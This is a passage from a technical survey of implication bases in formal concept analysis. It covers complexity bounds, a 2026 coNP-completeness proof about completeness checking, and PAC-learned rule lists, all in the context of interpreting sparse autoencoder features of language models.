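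With 20 such features there are 1,140 possible triples. Nearly all pairs are closed, so a triple is a pseudo-intent whenever it is not closed. About 420 triples never occur, and each gives a vacuous rule. Another 380 or so occur on so few inputs that some other feature happens to be active on all of them. Their rules are not vacuous and have a confidence of 1, but they hold only by chance. The basis therefore has roughly 800 rules with three features in the premise, even though the features are unrelated.

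Collecting more data refutes these rules, but it also replaces them with longer ones. For the same 20 features, the calculation gives:

| Inputs | Typical number of features in a premise | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 3 | 800 |
| 10⁶ | 6 | 26,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 115,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 15 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁰ | – | almost certainly none |

The number of rules rises at first because there are more sets of six or ten features than sets of three. It falls once the typical premise includes more than half of the vocabulary. The last rules disappear only once the table includes inputs on which 19 of the 20 features are active, and those are extremely rare.

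Makhalova, Buzmakov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discovery Data Topology with the Closure Structure* that a set that is closed in a sample stays closed when inputs are added. The lattice of closed sets therefore never shrinks as the sample grows, but the basis can grow or shrink, as it did in the London example. Comparing the basis sizes of two models is therefore risky unless both tables have the same number of inputs, and even then the comparison may come out differently at another sample size.

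Real regularities can make a small table's basis shorter. If two of the 20 features always fire together, they behave like one feature. This adds two rules to the basis, one in each direction, but it reduces the number of distinct triples from 1,140 to 969 and removes more than a hundred accidental rules. Something like this probably explains why the real tables had fewer rules than their shuffled copies. With enough inputs, the real tables would have more rules than the copies, because the accidental rules would disappear and leave the two real ones.

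### Average-case bounds

Kahn and Bazin prove a general bound for random tables. In their simplest model each cell has a mark with probability p, independently of all the others, and the number of inputs N is at most polynomial in the number of features M. The average number of proper premises for a single feature is then at most of the order of

$$M^{\,d\,\log_{1/p}(N(1-p))\;+\;c\,\ln\ln(N(1-p))},$$

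where c is a constant and d depends on how fast N grows with M (it equals 1 if N grows no faster than M). The main term in the exponent is close to the value of k at which $Np^k$ reaches 1. So the bound roughly counts the sets that are short enough to occur at least once, which is the same idea as in the example with 20 features.

A bound of this kind is quasi-polynomial. Its exponent grows with the logarithm of the table's size, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power but stays far below an exponential. Multiplying it by M bounds the total number of proper premises, and therefore the size of the canonical basis, which never has more rules than there are proper premises. Kahn and Bazin also prove a lower bound, but only for proper premises, so it doesn't guarantee that the canonical basis of a random table is large.

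The theorem's independence assumption fails for any table with real regularities but fits a column-shuffled copy much better, so the theorem is more informative about the copies than about the originals. A quasi-polynomial number of rules can also be large. Suppose a table has 3,072 independent features, as many as the smallest SAEs in the previous section, and 32 are active on an average input. With 9,216 inputs, each pair of features occurs together once on average. Of the 4.7 million pairs, about 1.7 million never occur together and another 2 million imply some third feature by chance, so the basis has at least 3.7 million rules.

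Kahn and Bazin also consider features with different frequencies, using a theorem from a 2015 paper by David and colleagues on random hypergraphs (collections of sets). In Kahn and Bazin's version, the average number of proper premises is at most polynomial if nearly all features are common. If a fixed share of the features are rare, the bound becomes exponential in the number of rare features. SAEs would fall under this worse bound because most of their features are rare.

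However, "rare" and "common" appear to have been swapped in the translation from hypergraphs to tables. Each edge of Kahn and Bazin's hypergraph consists of the features that are *inactive* on some input, so an element that is rarely in an edge is a feature that is nearly always active. Their formula for the probability of a rare feature, 1 − 1/ln M, also tends to 1 as M grows, although the text beside it gives the limit as 0. The bound from their simpler model also suggests a swap, since with 1,000 inputs the main term in its exponent is about 3 when p = 0.1 and about 44 when p = 0.9.

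Very rare features cannot cause exponential growth. Suppose no feature is active on more than x inputs. Each feature in a proper premise must reduce the set of inputs on which the whole premise is active, or else one could leave it out. The first feature leaves at most x inputs, and each further feature removes at least one of them, so a proper premise has at most x + 1 features. For a fixed x, the number of sets of at most that size is polynomial in M. This argument doesn't need independence, but it is only useful when x is small. In a table with millions of inputs, even a rare feature may be active on thousands.

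The exponential case applies to tables like Kuznetsov's, where the features that produce the rules are nearly always active. This holds no matter how many inactive features the vocabulary also contains.

### Bounds on the number of closed sets

More is known about the size of the lattice. Suppose one can pick c inputs and c features from a table so that each of these inputs lacks exactly one of these features, and a different one each time. This pattern is a contranominal scale of size c, and the ten-by-ten table with the empty basis is an example. A table that contains one has at least $2^c$ closed sets. Albano and Chornomaz proved a converse, which Albano restates: a table with n inputs and no contranominal scale of size c has at most

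$$\sum_{i=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{i}$$

closed sets, and some tables reach this number. A lattice can therefore only be very large if the table contains large patterns of this kind.

Makhalova and colleagues use a related quantity, the closure index. It is the smallest number $k$ such that every closed set is the closure of some set of at most $k$ features. At least one closed set needs $k$ features, and none of those features is redundant, so their $2^k$ subsets all have different closures and the lattice has at least $2^k$ closed sets.

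These bounds can be very loose. Wiki44k has 21,923 closed sets. Its largest contranominal scale has size 11, which gives a lower bound of 2,048. The upper bound also holds if n is the number of features, and with 101 features it gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁴.

They are even less informative about the basis. A lower bound on the size of the lattice implies no lower bound on the number of rules, because in a Boolean lattice every set is closed and no rules are needed. An upper bound does carry over, but with an extra factor, since the canonical basis has at most as many rules as the number of closed sets times the number of features. This follows from a complete list of rules that contains, for every closed set C and every feature a outside it, the rule from C and a together to their closure, plus a rule for the empty set if it is not closed. To see that the list is complete, suppose a set X obeys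 all the rules, and let C be a largest closed set inside X. If X had any further feature, one of the rules would put a larger closed set inside X, so X equals C and is closed. For Wiki44k the bound is 2.2 million rules, while the actual basis has 7,040.

In an experiment by Dürrschnabel and colleagues, removing features reduced the number of closed sets far more than the number of rules. They scored each feature by its part in contranominal scales and kept the lower-scoring half. In Mushroom, this reduced the closed sets from 238,710 to 426, a factor of 560, and the rules from 2,323 to 339, a factor of seven. They also state a lemma that removing features never enlarges the canonical basis. This is false in general, since removing the OR features from the enlarged version of Kuznetsov's table raises the number of rules back to a million.

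## The 2026 proof that completeness is hard to certify

The rule lists for the London table and Kuznetsov's table each came with a short argument that nothing was missing, which was possible because the tables were small or very regular. For an ordinary table, we need another way to check whether a list of correct rules is complete. *Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (Babin, 2026) proves that no fast method works for every table unless P = NP. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro produced the main proof, and Babin checked it. The result settles a question open for about thirty years.

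### Rules and irreducible closed sets

The theorem concerns two ways of describing the same closed sets. One is a list of rules, where the closed sets are those that obey every rule. The other is a list of closed sets whose intersections give all the rest. The shortest list of this second kind contains the irreducible closed sets, which are those that are not intersections of other closed sets. (The whole vocabulary doesn't count, because it is the intersection of no sets at all.)

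In the original London table, the irreducible closed sets are LCU, PCF, U and F. These are all the rows except the one for the unnamed city, which is redundant. The irreducible closed sets of any table are among its rows, so a table is already a description of the second kind, though it may include redundant rows.

There is an equivalent definition that is easier to use in proofs. A closed set is irreducible if, for some feature it lacks, no larger closed set lacks that feature too. This makes it easy to see how long the second description can get. Take n pairs of features and the n rules

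$$a_1b_1 \to x, \quad a_2b_2 \to x, \quad \dots, \quad a_nb_n \to x.$$

A closed set without x can't contain both features of any pair. The largest such sets leave out one feature from each pair, and there are $2^n$ ways to do that. *Translating between the representations of an acyclic convex geometry of bounded degree* (Defrain, Ohana and Vilmin, 2025) gives the general principle that the largest closed sets without x are the largest sets that contain neither x nor any premise that implies it.

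For n = 20, the 20 rules correspond to 1,048,576 irreducible closed sets without x, plus 40 that each lack exactly one paired feature. A table whose only implications are these rules and their consequences therefore needs more than a million inputs. Kuznetsov's table is the reverse, with 60 inputs and more than a million rules.

Because either description can be exponentially longer than the other, no algorithm can always translate between them in time polynomial in its input. Researchers therefore look for an output-polynomial algorithm, whose running time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. Such an algorithm may take a long time to produce a million rules but must be quick when there are only ten.

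### Translation and the completeness test

Khardon's 1995 paper *Translating between Horn Representations and their Characteristic Models* reduced both directions of translation to one yes-or-no question: given some rules and some closed sets that obey them, is the list of closed sets complete? An output-polynomial translation exists in either direction if and only if there is a fast way to answer this question.

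Half of the argument uses a time limit to test whether a list of correct rules is complete for a table. Suppose some algorithm computes the canonical basis of any table in output-polynomial time. If the list is complete, the canonical basis has at most as many rules as the list, so the algorithm must finish by a time we can calculate in advance. We run it until then. If it is still running, the list is incomplete. If it has finished, the list is complete exactly when every rule in the output follows from the list, which we can check by forward chaining.

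For the other half, Khardon used the completeness test to find a missing closed set when there is one. At each step, the method requires one more feature to be active and repeats the test to see whether some missing set still fits. Repeating the whole procedure produces the missing sets one at a time, and a learning algorithm by Angluin, Frazier and Pitt can use them as counterexamples to build the rules.

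The completeness question is in the class coNP, meaning that a "no" answer always has a short proof that is quick to check, in this case a single missing set. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and none has a fast algorithm unless P = NP. Khardon showed that a variant of the question, in which the listed sets may break the rules, is coNP-complete. The complexity of the case where every listed set is correct remained open.

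### Babin's reduction on a formula with one variable

Babin starts from 3-UNSAT, a standard coNP-complete problem. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining up to three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether every assignment of true and false makes at least one clause false. Babin turns the formula into a list of rules and a list of closed sets, and the list of closed sets is complete if and only if the answer is yes.

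The simplest example is a formula with one variable, z, and one clause, which just requires z to be true. The construction uses five features. The choice features p and q stand for "z is true" and "z is false". Two gates, $g_0$ and $g_1$, form a chain for the clause, and x is the target. There are four rules:

1. $q \to g_0$
2. $g_0\,p \to g_1$
3. $g_0\,q \to g_1$
4. $g_1 \to x$

The chain starts when z is false, since that makes the clause false. It moves on to $g_1$ if z has a value, whichever value that is, and then activates x. Babin's list for this formula has six closed sets, which can serve as the rows of a feature table:

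| Row | p | q | $g_0$ | $g_1$ | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | × | × | × | × |
| 2 | × | | × | × | × |
| 3 | × | | | × | × |
| 4 | × | | | | × |
| 5 | | | × | | × |
| 6 | | | × | | |

All four rules hold in this table, and all six rows are irreducible. But the set containing only p also obeys the rules, and it is not an intersection of rows, because every row with p also has x. This missing set represents the assignment that satisfies the formula. Equivalently, the list of rules is missing $p \to x$, which holds in the table but doesn't follow from the four rules.

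Adding a second clause that requires z to be false makes the formula unsatisfiable. The new clause has its own chain, $h_0$ and $h_1$, and four more rules: $p \to h_0$, $h_0\,p \to h_1$, $h_0\,q \to h_1$ and $h_1 \to x$. Babin's list for this formula has nine sets. This time p activates $h_0$, then $h_1$, then x, so $p \to x$ follows from the rules. A closed set without x can contain neither choice feature. The largest such set, $\{g_0, h_0\}$, is on the list, so nothing is missing from the list.

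For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the construction gives each variable two choice features and each clause a chain of n + 1 gates. A chain starts when the choices make its clause false, and it passes stage j only if variable j has a value. Babin lists n closed sets without x, one for each variable that might lack a value. Any closed set without x that isn't contained in one of these must give every variable a value without making any clause false, so it contains an assignment that satisfies the formula. If there is no such assignment, the list is complete.

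The gates keep the construction small. Without them, the condition that every variable has a value would take exponentially many rules, as it did in Kuznetsov's table before the OR features were added. With the gates, a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses of three literals gives 10,301 features, 20,400 rules and 285,750 listed sets. A modern solver would easily handle a formula that size, but no known method stays fast on every formula as the size grows.

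The theorem holds under strong restrictions. Each rule has at most three features in its premise and one in its conclusion. The rules are acyclic, so the features can be ranked with every conclusion above its premise. Every listed set is an irreducible closed set, and none is redundant. Neither list contains mistakes that could explain the difficulty.

### What earlier results had left open

Babin's theorem and Khardon's time-limit argument together imply that no output-polynomial algorithm computes the canonical basis unless P = NP. Several earlier results came close to ruling out such an algorithm but did not do so.

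In the 2004 paper with the exponential tables, Kuznetsov also proved that counting pseudo-intents is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Listing them in output-polynomial time could still have been possible, since such an algorithm may take exponential time when the list is exponentially long. The paper left open whether one can quickly recognise a single pseudo-intent, and in 2010 Babin and Kuznetsov proved that this problem is coNP-complete. Their result didn't settle whether output-polynomial listing is possible either. A good listing algorithm wouldn't necessarily give a good test for a single pseudo-intent, because the list to search might be far too long.

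In the 2008 report *Some Computational Problems Related to Pseudo-intents*, Sertkaya studied a more relevant question, which is whether a table has any pseudo-intents besides the ones already given. Sertkaya showed that if this question has no fast algorithm, neither does listing all the pseudo-intents, but proved only that the question is at least as hard as the hypergraph transversal problem. That problem is to find all the minimal sets that share an element with every set in a given collection. Nobody knows an output-polynomial algorithm for it, but Fredman and Khachiyan found one that comes close, with an exponent that grows only logarithmically. So an algorithm almost as fast for the canonical basis was still conceivable.

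Other results depended on the order of the list. Distel, in *Hardness of Enumerating Pseudo-Intents in the Lectic Order*, ordered sets by writing each as a binary number, and proved that it is coNP-hard to decide whether n given pseudo-intents are the first n in that order. Distel and Sertkaya (2011), in *On the complexity of enumerating pseudo-intents*, showed that no algorithm can list pseudo-intents in a specified lexicographic order with polynomial delay between them, unless P = NP. Their only result for algorithms that can choose their own order was the comparison with hypergraph transversals.

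They also studied minimal pseudo-intents, which contain no smaller pseudo-intent. These are easy to recognise, but no output-polynomial algorithm can list them all unless P = NP. This result did not settle whether such an algorithm can list all pseudo-intents, because the full list can be much longer than the list of minimal ones, and the algorithm is allowed more time when its output is longer. That question stayed open until Babin's proof.

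Babin's theorem also rules out an output-polynomial algorithm for the opposite translation, from rules to irreducible closed sets. In 2025, Defrain and colleagues still called that problem's complexity "widely open".

### Checking one rule, a whole list, or the network

Checking that a rule is correct for a table of model features takes one pass through the inputs. No fast method works in general for checking that a list of correct rules is complete, even with the whole table available. The procedure of Arias and Balcázar doesn't help, because it only simplifies a list and can't add a rule that doesn't already follow from it.

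A critic can show that an explanation is incomplete by presenting one rule that holds in the table but doesn't follow from the list. In general, there is no short proof that an explanation is complete, unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The missing rule need not be vacuous or especially rare. In the six-row table, $p \to x$ has a support of one half. In the 50-variable example, any satisfying assignment gives a missing rule in which the assignment's 50 choice features together imply x. The construction guarantees this rule a support of at least 3.6 per cent, so a threshold of 1 per cent would not remove it.

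Checking whether a rule is correct is easy with a table but hard with the network itself, because the rule must hold for every possible input, including those missing from the table. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". Verifying even one such rule is coNP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for Boolean networks, whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. The proof for ReLU networks uses a network that outputs 1 when its input satisfies a given formula and less than 1 otherwise. The rule that the output is always below 1 then holds if and only if no input satisfies the formula.

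Wurm calls a set of rules exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input, and proves that deciding whether a set is exhaustive is coNP-hard for most of the rule types he considers. Exhaustiveness differs from completeness in a table but serves a similar purpose. He also proves that if a ReLU network satisfies a finite, exhaustive set of rules that only place conditions on one input and its output at a time, the network must compute a constant function. If the output varies, there is a small box of inputs in which each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. Rearranging the outputs inside the box gives a different network that still satisfies every rule. The argument needs continuous inputs. For a Boolean network, a set with one rule for each possible input is always exhaustive, but $n$ binary inputs would require $2^n$ rules.

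### Easier cases and practical algorithms

Babin's theorem is about the worst case, and some restricted classes of table are provably easier. Defrain and colleagues found efficient algorithms for acyclic rules when there is a fixed limit on how many premises any feature appears in, or on how many rules have it as their conclusion. For such tables, one can compute a smallest basis in time polynomial in the size of the table. Babin's construction has neither limit, because every choice feature appears in a premise for each clause and x is the conclusion of one rule per clause.

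It isn't clear how many tables of SAE features would qualify. Even the London table doesn't, because its rules form a cycle in which London implies city, and city and UK together imply London.

Another special case is a table in which every subset of a row is closed, such as the one with three active features out of ten. Sertkaya showed that listing the pseudo-intents of such a table is equivalent to the hypergraph transversal problem, so Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithm applies. Babin's result does not settle the exact complexity of that problem.

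General-purpose algorithms often work well for tables of moderate size. *LinCbO* (Janostik, Konecny and Krajča, 2020) presents one that goes through candidate sets in an order that puts every set after its subsets. The algorithm extends each candidate using the rules found so far, except any whose premise equals the whole set. The result is always either a closed set or a pseudo-intent, and comparing it with its closure in the table shows which. In the London table, CU stays unchanged and its closure is LCU, so the algorithm records the rule CU → L. When it reaches CUF, the rules already found extend that set to the whole vocabulary, which is closed, so it adds no rule.

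Much of LinCbO's speed comes from how it applies the rules. Each rule has a counter for the features in its premise that are not yet active, and the rule fires when the counter reaches zero. When the algorithm moves to a larger set, it keeps the old counters and updates them only for the new features. On the table with the longest rule list in the tests, this cut the time from 17,424 seconds to 4,437.

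The running times below are from Janostik and colleagues, who ran the tests on a server with 64 GB of memory:

| Dataset | Inputs | Features | Closed sets | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma telescope | 19,020 | 202 | 1,376,212 | 654,028 | 74 minutes |
| Metabolic network | 65,554 | 144 | 13,262,627 | 42,992 | 32 minutes |
| Space shuttle | 43,500 | 178 | 38,199,148 | 936 | 4.4 hours |

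The shuttle table has the fewest rules and took the longest. LinCbO visits every closed set while finding the pseudo-intents, so a short rule list can still take a long time to find. The extreme case is a table like the earlier one with ten inputs, 1,024 closed sets and no rules. LinCbO went through all 262,144 closed sets of an 18-feature version in 0.15 seconds, but a 50-feature version would have about 10¹⁵ closed sets. Kuznetsov pointed out that a single scan of the table is enough to recognise this case.

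These tables have at most 202 features, while the smallest SAEs discussed earlier have 3,072. Computing an exact basis may still be practical for a small selection of SAE features, but for larger vocabularies it is more realistic to learn an approximate basis from samples.

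## Approximate bases learned by sampling

No fast method computes exact bases in general, so an alternative is a probably approximately correct (PAC) basis, a rule list that is probably close to an exact basis. The idea dates from the 1990s. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2017) restated it for formal concept analysis and tested how useful such bases are.

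They measure closeness by the Horn distance. For a rule list H and a table K with vocabulary M, it is

$$\mathrm{dist}(H,K)=\frac{|\mathrm{Mod}(H)\,\triangle\,\mathrm{Int}(K)|}{2^{|M|}}.$$

Mod(H) contains the sets that obey every rule in H, Int(K) contains the closed sets of the table, and Mod(H) △ Int(K) contains the sets in only one of the two. In the original London table, 7 of the 32 feature sets are closed. Leaving UF → LPC out of the canonical basis makes UF look closed, so the distance is 1/32. With an empty list of rules, all 32 sets look closed and the distance is 25/32. The false rule ∅ → LPCUF, under which every feature is always active, misclassifies only the six closed sets other than the whole vocabulary. Its distance is 6/32, so by this measure it is much better than an empty list.

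A method produces a PAC basis if the distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Borchmann and colleagues call ε the accuracy and δ the confidence. A lower δ is better because δ limits the probability of failure. This use of "confidence" is unrelated to the confidence of a rule.

### Learning rules from counterexamples

The method adapts HORN1, an algorithm by Angluin, Frazier and Pitt that builds a list of rules using two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given feature set is closed. An equivalence query checks whether the current list is sound and complete, and returns a counterexample if not. A positive counterexample is a closed set that violates some rule on the list, and a negative counterexample is a set that satisfies every rule but is not closed.

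For the London table, the algorithm might begin like this:

1. The list is empty, and the counterexample is LP, which is not closed. HORN1 adds the strongest rule with that premise, LP → LPCUF.
2. The next counterexample is LC, which obeys this rule but is not closed. It overlaps the premise LP in L, which is not closed either, so HORN1 shortens the premise and the rule becomes L → LPCUF.
3. LCU is closed but breaks the new rule. HORN1 deletes the features missing from LCU from the conclusion, which leaves the correct rule L → CU.
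4. UF obeys that rule but is not closed. Its overlap with L is the empty set, which is closed, so HORN1 can't shorten the premise. It adds UF → LPCUF, which is already correct.

Arias and Balcázar proved that the process always ends at the canonical basis, whatever counterexamples it receives. With n features and m rules, it needs on the order of mn equivalence queries and m²n membership queries. Answering a membership query takes one pass through the table, but answering an equivalence query includes solving the completeness problem that Babin proved hard.

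Borchmann and colleagues therefore replace the equivalence query with random draws, a technique from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In round i, the algorithm draws up to

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(i-\log_2\delta)\right\rceil$$

feature sets, with every subset of M equally likely. If one of them is a counterexample, HORN1 uses it and the next round begins. If none is, the algorithm stops. For ε = δ = 0.01, this means 765 draws in round 1 and 1,665 in round 10.

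This is enough because, if the distance still exceeds ε, each draw finds a counterexample with probability greater than ε, so the probability that every draw in round i misses is less than δ/2^i. These bounds sum to δ over all rounds, so the probability of stopping too early is less than δ. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the basis, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, proved that far fewer draws are enough in late rounds. They allow a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)) in round i, and the sum over all rounds is also no more than δ. With the same settings, round 1,000 takes 1,833 draws instead of 100,665.

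### Results on small tables

Borchmann and colleagues tested the method on 2,835 tables from BibSonomy, a bookmark-sharing site. Each table had 12 features and a canonical basis of 1 to 189 rules. They defined precision as the share of learned rules that hold in the table, and recall as the share of canonical rules that follow from the learned ones. The average distance was always below ε, usually far below. Precision and recall were close to 1 for small ε and fell roughly exponentially as ε increased. Changing δ made little difference.

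Another experiment started with 4,500 random tables with ten features and used only the 3,939 whose bases had at least ten rules. At ε = 0.01, precision and recall both averaged 0.999.

However, ten features have only 1,024 subsets. Building a list of ten rules takes at least ten counterexamples, so the final test comes in round 11 or later. For ε = δ = 0.01, round 11 has 1,765 draws, which would cover about 82 per cent of the subsets. The method does well here partly because it checks nearly all the subsets, which isn't possible with a hundred features.

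A case study with 13 airlines and the nine regions they fly to gave more mixed results. With ε = δ = 0.1, one run recovered 12 of the 13 rules in the canonical basis. It replaced the missing rule with a rule that any airline flying to seven particular regions flies to all nine. Borchmann and colleagues say that this rule still has very high confidence in the table. But Lufthansa is the only airline that flies to all seven regions, and it doesn't fly to the Caribbean, so the rule's confidence is zero.

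At ε = 0.5, a run returned five rules at a distance of only about 0.11. Under one of these rules, any airline that serves both Europe and Asia Pacific flies everywhere, but ten of the 13 airlines serve both and none flies everywhere. Borchmann and colleagues concluded that the list was hardly usable.

### A false rule that passes on sparse features

For sparse features, even a very small ε guarantees almost nothing. Suppose a table has 100 features and a million closed sets. The rule ∅ → M, under which everything is always active, has one closed set, the whole vocabulary, which is closed in every table. It is wrong about the other 999,999, so its distance is

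$$\frac{999{,}999}{2^{100}}\approx 8\times10^{-25}.$$

The rule is within any practical ε of the truth. At a billion draws per second, finding one counterexample would take about 40 million years on average. These numbers are realistic. The Wiki44k table from an earlier section has 101 features and only 21,923 closed sets, so for that table the same rule is at a distance of about 9 × 10⁻²⁷ from the truth.

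For a Top-K SAE with 3,072 features and k = 32, no closed set except the whole vocabulary has more than 32 features. The distance is therefore less than 10⁻⁸⁴⁸, whatever the language model does.

The error comes from drawing feature sets uniformly. A uniform draw from 3,072 features contains about 1,536 of them, but an input activates at most 32, so almost every draw is a combination that never occurs. The false rule holds for these combinations because, in the table, they imply every feature.

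HORN1 would not normally return ∅ → M itself, because it never shortens a premise to a closed set and the empty set is usually closed. But every rule starts with the whole vocabulary as its conclusion, and only a closed set can weaken it. If the draws never include a closed set, every rule keeps that conclusion.

A small example from Yarullin and Obiedkov shows this. Their table describes eight organisms by nine properties, and its canonical basis has ten rules. With ε = 0.05, the algorithm returned seven rules at a distance of 4/512, or 0.008. One rule was that any organism that breast-feeds has all nine properties, and another was that any dicotyledon does. The dog and the bean break these rules, so the list is wrong about two of the eight organisms despite the small distance.

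On dense tables, by contrast, an approximate basis can be much smaller than the exact one. In Kuznetsov's table with 60 inputs, a set is not closed exactly when it contains at least one feature from every pair but not $m_0$. This is true of 3²⁰ of the 2⁴¹ subsets, so the empty list of rules is at a distance of about 0.0016. The empty list is therefore an approximate basis at ε = 0.01, although the exact basis has 1,048,576 rules.

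### Comparing closures instead of closed sets

Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, pointed out the problem with sparse data themselves. They added a stronger distance, which they credit to Babin's 2012 thesis. It is the share of feature sets whose closure under the rules differs from their closure in the table. A set that is closed under the rules but not in the table, or the reverse, has two different closures, so this distance is never smaller than the Horn distance.

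To test its current rules, the algorithm draws a random set X and applies the rules until nothing new appears, giving a set Y. If X → Y fails in the table, some input violates it and serves as a positive counterexample. If X → Y holds but Y is not closed in the table, Y is a negative counterexample. A random set can therefore be useful even if it is closed neither under the rules nor in the table.

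Borchmann and colleagues still drew sets uniformly, however, so the stronger measure has the same problem in this example. The rule ∅ → M gives every set the whole vocabulary as its closure. This is correct for every set X that never occurs, so the rule can only be wrong about sets of features that are active together on some input. Suppose each input activates ten of the 100 features and so contains 1,024 sets. Every row is closed, so the table has at most a million different rows, and at most about a billion sets occur. The rule's distance therefore rises to at most 8 × 10⁻²², which is still small enough to pass.

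The stronger measure helps with dense tables. If even one input activated 99 of the 100 features, half of all feature sets would be active on it, and the rule would be wrong about all of them.

A list of true rules can also be uninformative. In a sparse table, it should be easy to find 17 non-overlapping pairs of features that never fire together. Each pair gives a vacuous rule with the whole vocabulary as its conclusion. A uniformly drawn set of features contains none of these pairs with probability (3/4)¹⁷, or about 0.0075, and the rules give the correct closure for every other set. The 17 rules are all true and pass both tests at ε = 0.01, but they give no information about which features activate together.

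This probably explains why so few rules achieved high recall in the 2018 experiments on a table of 699 breast cancer cases. The table's canonical basis has 10,739 rules, but at ε = 0.01 the algorithm returned between 38 and 50, with a recall of 0.99 or 1.00. Recall was the share of uniformly drawn feature sets for which the returned rules derive everything that the table implies. The features came from nine measurements with up to ten values each, plus a diagnosis. If all ten values occur for each measurement, the probability that a uniformly drawn set gives no measurement more than one value is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nearly every set in the recall test was therefore contradictory, and a few dozen rules about incompatible values were enough to score well.

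### Drawing from the model's own inputs

Borchmann and colleagues proved in 2017 that the guarantee holds for any distribution over feature sets, not only the uniform one, if the distance is redefined as the probability of drawing a set that is closed under either the learned basis or the exact one, but not both. One could therefore draw a set by picking a random input and taking all the features active on it.

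Sampling complete rows immediately refutes ∅ → M, but the empty list of rules then passes with a distance of exactly zero. Every row is closed both in the table and under the empty list. Comparing closures makes no difference, because both closures of a row are the row itself. Complete rows can refute false rules but can never reveal missing ones. Finding the missing rule L → CU requires a set such as L or LC, which is only part of a row.

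The main later work therefore samples subsets of rows. *Approximate Computation of Exact Association Rules*, by Bansal, Kailasam and Obiedkov, picks an input with probability proportional to $2^k$, where $k$ is its number of active features, and then picks one of the $2^k$ subsets of those features uniformly. Each feature set is thus drawn with probability proportional to the number of inputs on which all its features are active. The paper's version of HORN1 also gives each new rule its correct conclusion from the start, so every rule the algorithm returns holds in the table.

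They compared this with uniform draws on several real tables. The learned lists had these sizes at ε = 0.1, using the stronger measure:

| Table | Features | Rules in canonical basis | Rules from uniform draws | Rules from frequency-based draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 122 | 71,787 | 48 | 20,882 |
| Mushroom | 119 | 2,323 | 95 | 577 |
| Connect | 114 | 86,583 | 120 | 10,774 |
| Chess | 75 | 73,162 | 64 | 6,514 |

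For the Census table, changing the distribution used to draw feature sets made the approximate basis more than 400 times longer at the same ε. So the length of an approximate basis can't measure a table's complexity unless one also states how the feature sets were drawn.

Bansal and colleagues also checked what share of the sets allowed by the learned rules were closed, using the most frequent quarter of the features. Frequency-based draws raised this share from 69 per cent to 100 per cent for Chess, but only from 0.03 per cent to 1.8 per cent for Census. The list of 20,882 rules for Census therefore still allowed about 54 times as many sets as it should have. Learning that list took 24 minutes on 40 threads, while LinCbO, the exact algorithm from the previous section, took three minutes. For Chess, the approximate method took under three minutes and LinCbO took 65 hours. Bansal and colleagues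 found that the method did worst on sparse tables, where the basis is not much smaller than the set of closed sets. This is discouraging for SAEs, because their tables are usually much sparser than the Census table, which is 8 per cent filled.

The factor $2^k$ causes another problem for SAEs that don't fix the number of active features. An input with 60 active features is $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) times as likely to be picked as one with 32. A few inputs with unusually many active features could therefore make up almost all the draws.

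Obiedkov and Sertkaya (2025), in *PAC Learning of Concept Inclusions for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering (Extended Abstract)*, avoid this by picking an individual uniformly at random and then a uniformly random subset of its properties. They learned rules about classes of things, and measured error by drawing rules instead of feature sets and counting those that follow from only one of the two lists. They then used the learned rules to fill in missing class memberships.

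In one dataset with 58 classes and 112,320 individuals, the recorded facts alone gave 10 per cent of the correct memberships. Adding rules learned from uniform draws hardly raised this figure. About 25 rules learned from draws based on the individuals, with ε = 0.01, recovered 99 per cent of the correct memberships.

For a model, frequency-based sampling picks an input at random, with each input equally likely, and then a random subset of its active features. Vacuous rules, whose premises hold in no input, don't affect the error because their premises are never drawn. In one of the artificial tables that Bansal and colleagues used, all five canonical rules are vacuous. Frequency-based sampling found none of them. Uniform sampling found all five, as did running the uniform test first and then the frequency-based test.

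The learned list can also omit rare rules. A drawn set can trigger a rule only if it comes from an input on which the whole premise is active, so leaving a valid rule out of an otherwise complete list adds at most the rule's support to the error. If London fires on one input in 100,000, omitting L → CU adds at most 0.00001. A list could lack a thousand such rules and still pass at ε = 0.01.

### Querying a model without a table

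All these methods assume that one can check whether a set is closed. This is easy with a fixed table, but the guarantee then covers only that table. A more natural question to put to a model directly is whether a combination of features can occur, which is different from asking whether the set is closed.

If the London table had no sentence about an unnamed city, C would still be closed because it is the intersection of the London and Paris rows, but it would never occur alone. If HORN1 receives C as a negative counterexample, it adds the rule C → LPCUF. The London sentence reduces this to C → LU, and the Paris sentence then removes the rest of the conclusion. The rule now has no effect, so C is a counterexample again, and the process can repeat forever.

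In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) adapted HORN1 to stop this loop. Once the rejected set is an intersection of accepted ones, their algorithm excludes it with a rule that has "or" in its conclusion. In the example, the rule is that if C is active, so is at least one of L, P, U and F. The algorithm then always terminates, but it can take exponential time if there are many such sets. They tested it on BERT-based language models by turning combinations of gender, occupation, period and location into sentences, and the extracted rules revealed gender biases about occupations.

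In 2018, Borchmann and colleagues instead replaced each membership query with questions about rules, since a set X is closed exactly when no rule X → a holds for any feature a outside X. This works well for a table, but Wurm showed that answering even one such question for a network can be intractable.

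## Concept lattices built from the features of Gemma-2-2B

The largest real tables in the last two sections had about 200 features. Zhang and colleagues built much larger ones from 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They studied concept lattices rather than rule lists, but their results indicate which regularities a rule list for such a table could contain. The table's dimensions are also enough to estimate roughly how long the list would be.

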